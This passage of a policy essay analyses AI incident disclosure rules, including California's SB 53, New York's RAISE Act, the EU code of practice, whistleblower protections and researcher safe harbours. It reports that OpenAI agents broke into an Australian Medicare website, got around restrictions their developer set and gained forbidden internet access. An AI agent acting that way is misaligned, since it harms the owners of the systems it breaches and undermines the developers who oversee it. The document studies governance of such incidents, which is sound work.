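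How a developer notifies an agency also matters. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which also received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. A rule can prevent such delays by naming an address and listing the facts a notice must contain.

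Finally, a developer must face a penalty for filing a false report or none at all. In the earlier example, the developer lost 10 by admitting an incident and 20 by being found out, so it kept quiet if the chance of exposure was below half. A fine of 20 for silence would lower that threshold to a quarter. If outsiders had only a 5% chance of discovering the incident, the fine would have to exceed 180 to make reporting the better choice. Low odds are realistic, because Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

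### Why a developer may prefer not to know

As the earlier disclosure example showed, a developer that is allowed to hide bad results has a reason to test, and a duty to publish would remove that reason. Steven Shavell analysed this effect in 1994, and he and A. Mitchell Polinsky applied the reasoning to dangerous products in 2012. Customers benefit when the law makes firms share what they already know about a product's risks. But firms gather less information under such a law, so customers may end up knowing less.

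The developer in the earlier example bears 10% of the harm from its model. Its $2 million test finds a flaw one time in ten and saves it an average of $3 million per test, so it runs the test. If a law made it publish every flaw it finds, even after a repair, and each publication cost it $15 million in sales that go to rivals, the average saving would fall to $1.5 million, which is less than the test costs. The developer would stop testing, and society would lose a test worth $46 million.

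If the law also requires the test, the developer can no longer avoid learning about a flaw by not testing. It spends the $2 million, finds the flaw one time in ten, and repairs it because leaving it would cost more. On average, the developer is half a million dollars worse off than if it hadn't tested, while society gets its $46 million back. The developer may still prefer a lax test, so the law should require it to publish the result, how it tested, and who did the testing.

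Voluntary disclosure is still better for tests that the law can't require. Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks of a new test for a danger that no legislator has heard of. If she would have to publish whatever she found, her managers might not let her try it. If the company can repair the flaw quietly, its customers and everyone else at risk from its model are safer. But rivals with the same flaw won't hear about it. A private report to a regulator could fix that with less harm to the developer than publication.

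Polinsky and Shavell also found that the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference under strict liability. Customers who expect full compensation for any harm don't care about the risk, so bad news about a product doesn't lower its price. This result is of little help with frontier models, because many victims are not customers and will never be fully compensated.

The preference for not knowing also appears in other dangerous industries. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that oversight of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies followed formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted.

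A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives developers the same incentive not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company says this review costs more than $500,000 a day, covers about 50 petabytes of data and has led it to notify more than 100 organisations. A developer that had not done such a review would have saved the money and had far fewer incidents to report. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep records of what they do.

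### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

California and New York have passed similar laws on disclosure by frontier developers. The EU AI Act sets broad duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
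| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Developers of such models; the code covers only its signatories |
| What the public gets | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
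| What the regulator gets | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | A full report on each model by its launch |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
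| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turns some voluntary commitments into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. The developer can weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on a new model by the day of release, a rule that would have settled most of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would have struggled to use that exemption for a model anyone could use for free.

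SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run. The developer describes its approach in its framework, then publishes summaries of the assessments it carried out under that framework, so a company that promises few tests has few results to disclose. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. The term covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if the result is death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic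 risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only from large developers. A company with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. OpenAI spends $1 million on its incident review every two days. California's suit against OpenAI relied on older laws rather than SB 53.

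New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of an incident but sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. That period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by continuing to investigate. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and can consider additional reporting requirements. Victims can't sue a developer themselves under the act.

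The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines that start when a developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report that includes an analysis of the cause within 60 days of the resolution.

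Signatories still have some room to decide what counts as serious. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting an incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but only for the separate category of high-risk AI systems. The potential fines are much larger than in the United States. A company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion.

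### What the Medicare break-in would have triggered

The dates in this table assume that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 12 August. If it knew earlier, the reports would have been due earlier.

| Rule | Would the break-in count? | Report due if it did | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, if already in force | Almost certainly not | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services |
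| EU code of practice | Possibly | 17 August | The EU's AI Office |
| What OpenAI did | No legal trigger needed | 10 September | Services Australia |

Nobody died, nobody stole model weights, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The closest provision in the American laws covers a model that deceives its developer, but this agent got past the blocks on someone else's website. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because OpenAI's agents also got around restrictions the company had placed on them. California would still have to show that the agents had used deception against OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

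The EU code is more promising because it covers serious cyberattacks even if they injure no one. OpenAI could argue that reading aggregate statistics and file names was not serious, or that an internal evaluation that affected an Australian website has too little to do with the European market. The code covers a model's entire lifecycle, which strengthens the case for reporting but doesn't settle how far the EU's authority extends.

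A larger gap in the incident-reporting duties of California, New York and the EU is that none requires the developer to tell the owner of a system that its agent broke into it. OpenAI could have fully met any of these duties without telling Services Australia about the hole in its website. The deadlines also do nothing about slow detection. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied, the report would still have come 58 days after the break-in.

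Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. To cover a case like Medicare, the rule would have to apply to any unauthorised access, even if no one was hurt. It should also require a short notice to the owner within a few days, before the developer has finished its investigation.

### Full detail for the regulator, a summary for the public

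Developers object that disclosure can help attackers and rivals. Legislators can address much of this objection with graded disclosure, which gives a regulator the full record and the public a summary. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the report on a new model without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The developer can remove details from the public version if publishing them would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

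A regulator that has both the private and public versions of a report can check whether the public one is a fair summary. METR did this with Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version sounded more certain than the private one about how much AI was speeding up research. METR could only criticise the difference, but a regulator could be given the power to order a correction.

California's version is weaker. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to explain the redaction and keep the original for five years, but not to send the original to the state. The state receives only a summary of developers' assessments of risks from internal use. Earlier drafts of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments. A misleading summary is hard to catch if neither the public nor the regulator routinely sees the full record.

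Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest that only governments receive details of current and planned training runs. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. These categories of information are hard to separate, because a new alignment technique may reduce a risk and also be a commercial secret.

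Graded disclosure depends on a regulator that acts on what it reads. Kolt and colleagues list four things the regulator needs: the ability to protect secrets, enough technical knowledge to understand the reports, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. New York's office will charge large developers for its running costs, which should help it hire staff. This funding won't help if a government is reluctant to slow down companies it considers strategically important.

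The public will have trouble noticing such a failure. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A total of four incidents, for example, wouldn't show whether one developer caused all of them or whether anyone at the agency followed up. The agencies could also publish how many reports arrived on time, how long each review took and how many led to a repair, without helping attackers.

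For less serious cases, Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's aviation database. Pilots report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. A similar system could collect AI incidents that no law could force anyone to disclose because only the people involved know about them. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, however, because few companies train frontier models.

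Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, similar to the American rules that require listed companies to disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors. An AI rule would need a different trigger, because an agent can do a lot of damage to strangers without much effect on its developer's share price.

Developers may also fear that plaintiffs will use their reports against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make reporting less risky, although a victim who obtained a report could still use the facts in it.

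### Employees who speak up

A regulator that receives no report can't easily tell whether nothing happened or the developer kept quiet, but employees may know. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

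These rights cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices that someone has switched off a monitor would have to rely on an older California law, which protects employees more generally when they report violations. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill, although contractors may do some of the testing.

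SB 53 protects employees' reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, the owners of hacked systems or outside evaluators. An OpenAI engineer who told METR about a disabled monitor would therefore not be protected for that conversation, even if the same report to the attorney general would qualify. The law may not have helped the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, reportedly over information they shared during an outside collaboration. A legislature could extend protection to conversations with approved evaluators who have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential.

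Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reporting may be too slow in an emergency. If someone had used the channel in late May 2026 to report that OpenAI's agents had gained forbidden internet access, the directors might not have heard until August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

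New York's law has no matching protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. The EU code covers anyone, possibly including contractors, who learned of a systemic risk through work for the developer and reports it to the authorities. But it lists non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. The EU's separate whistleblower directive gives firmer legal protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

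US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the developer has broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill covers reports to the government, Congress and the worker's superiors, so it wouldn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

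### Researchers outside the company

Independent researchers can find flaws that a developer has missed or would rather not publish. But to test a model's safeguards, they often have to make requests that the developer's terms of use forbid. The developer can close their accounts, and they may worry that it will sue them.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours for researchers who test AI models in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. Under the legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue these researchers, and the technical one would stop developers from suspending their accounts. Someone independent of the developer would ideally decide who qualified, since a company could otherwise exclude its critics.

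A developer's promise can protect researchers from that developer, but not from prosecutors or from other people whose systems they test. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits. It also fits some AI research poorly, because asking a chatbot how to make a pathogen may reveal a dangerous fault without any break-in.

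A law could make these protections more reliable for researchers who avoid harm, protect private data and give the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it. It would help only with models that outsiders can use. Independent researchers could not have tested the agent that broke into the Medicare site, because it was running inside OpenAI and they had no access to it.
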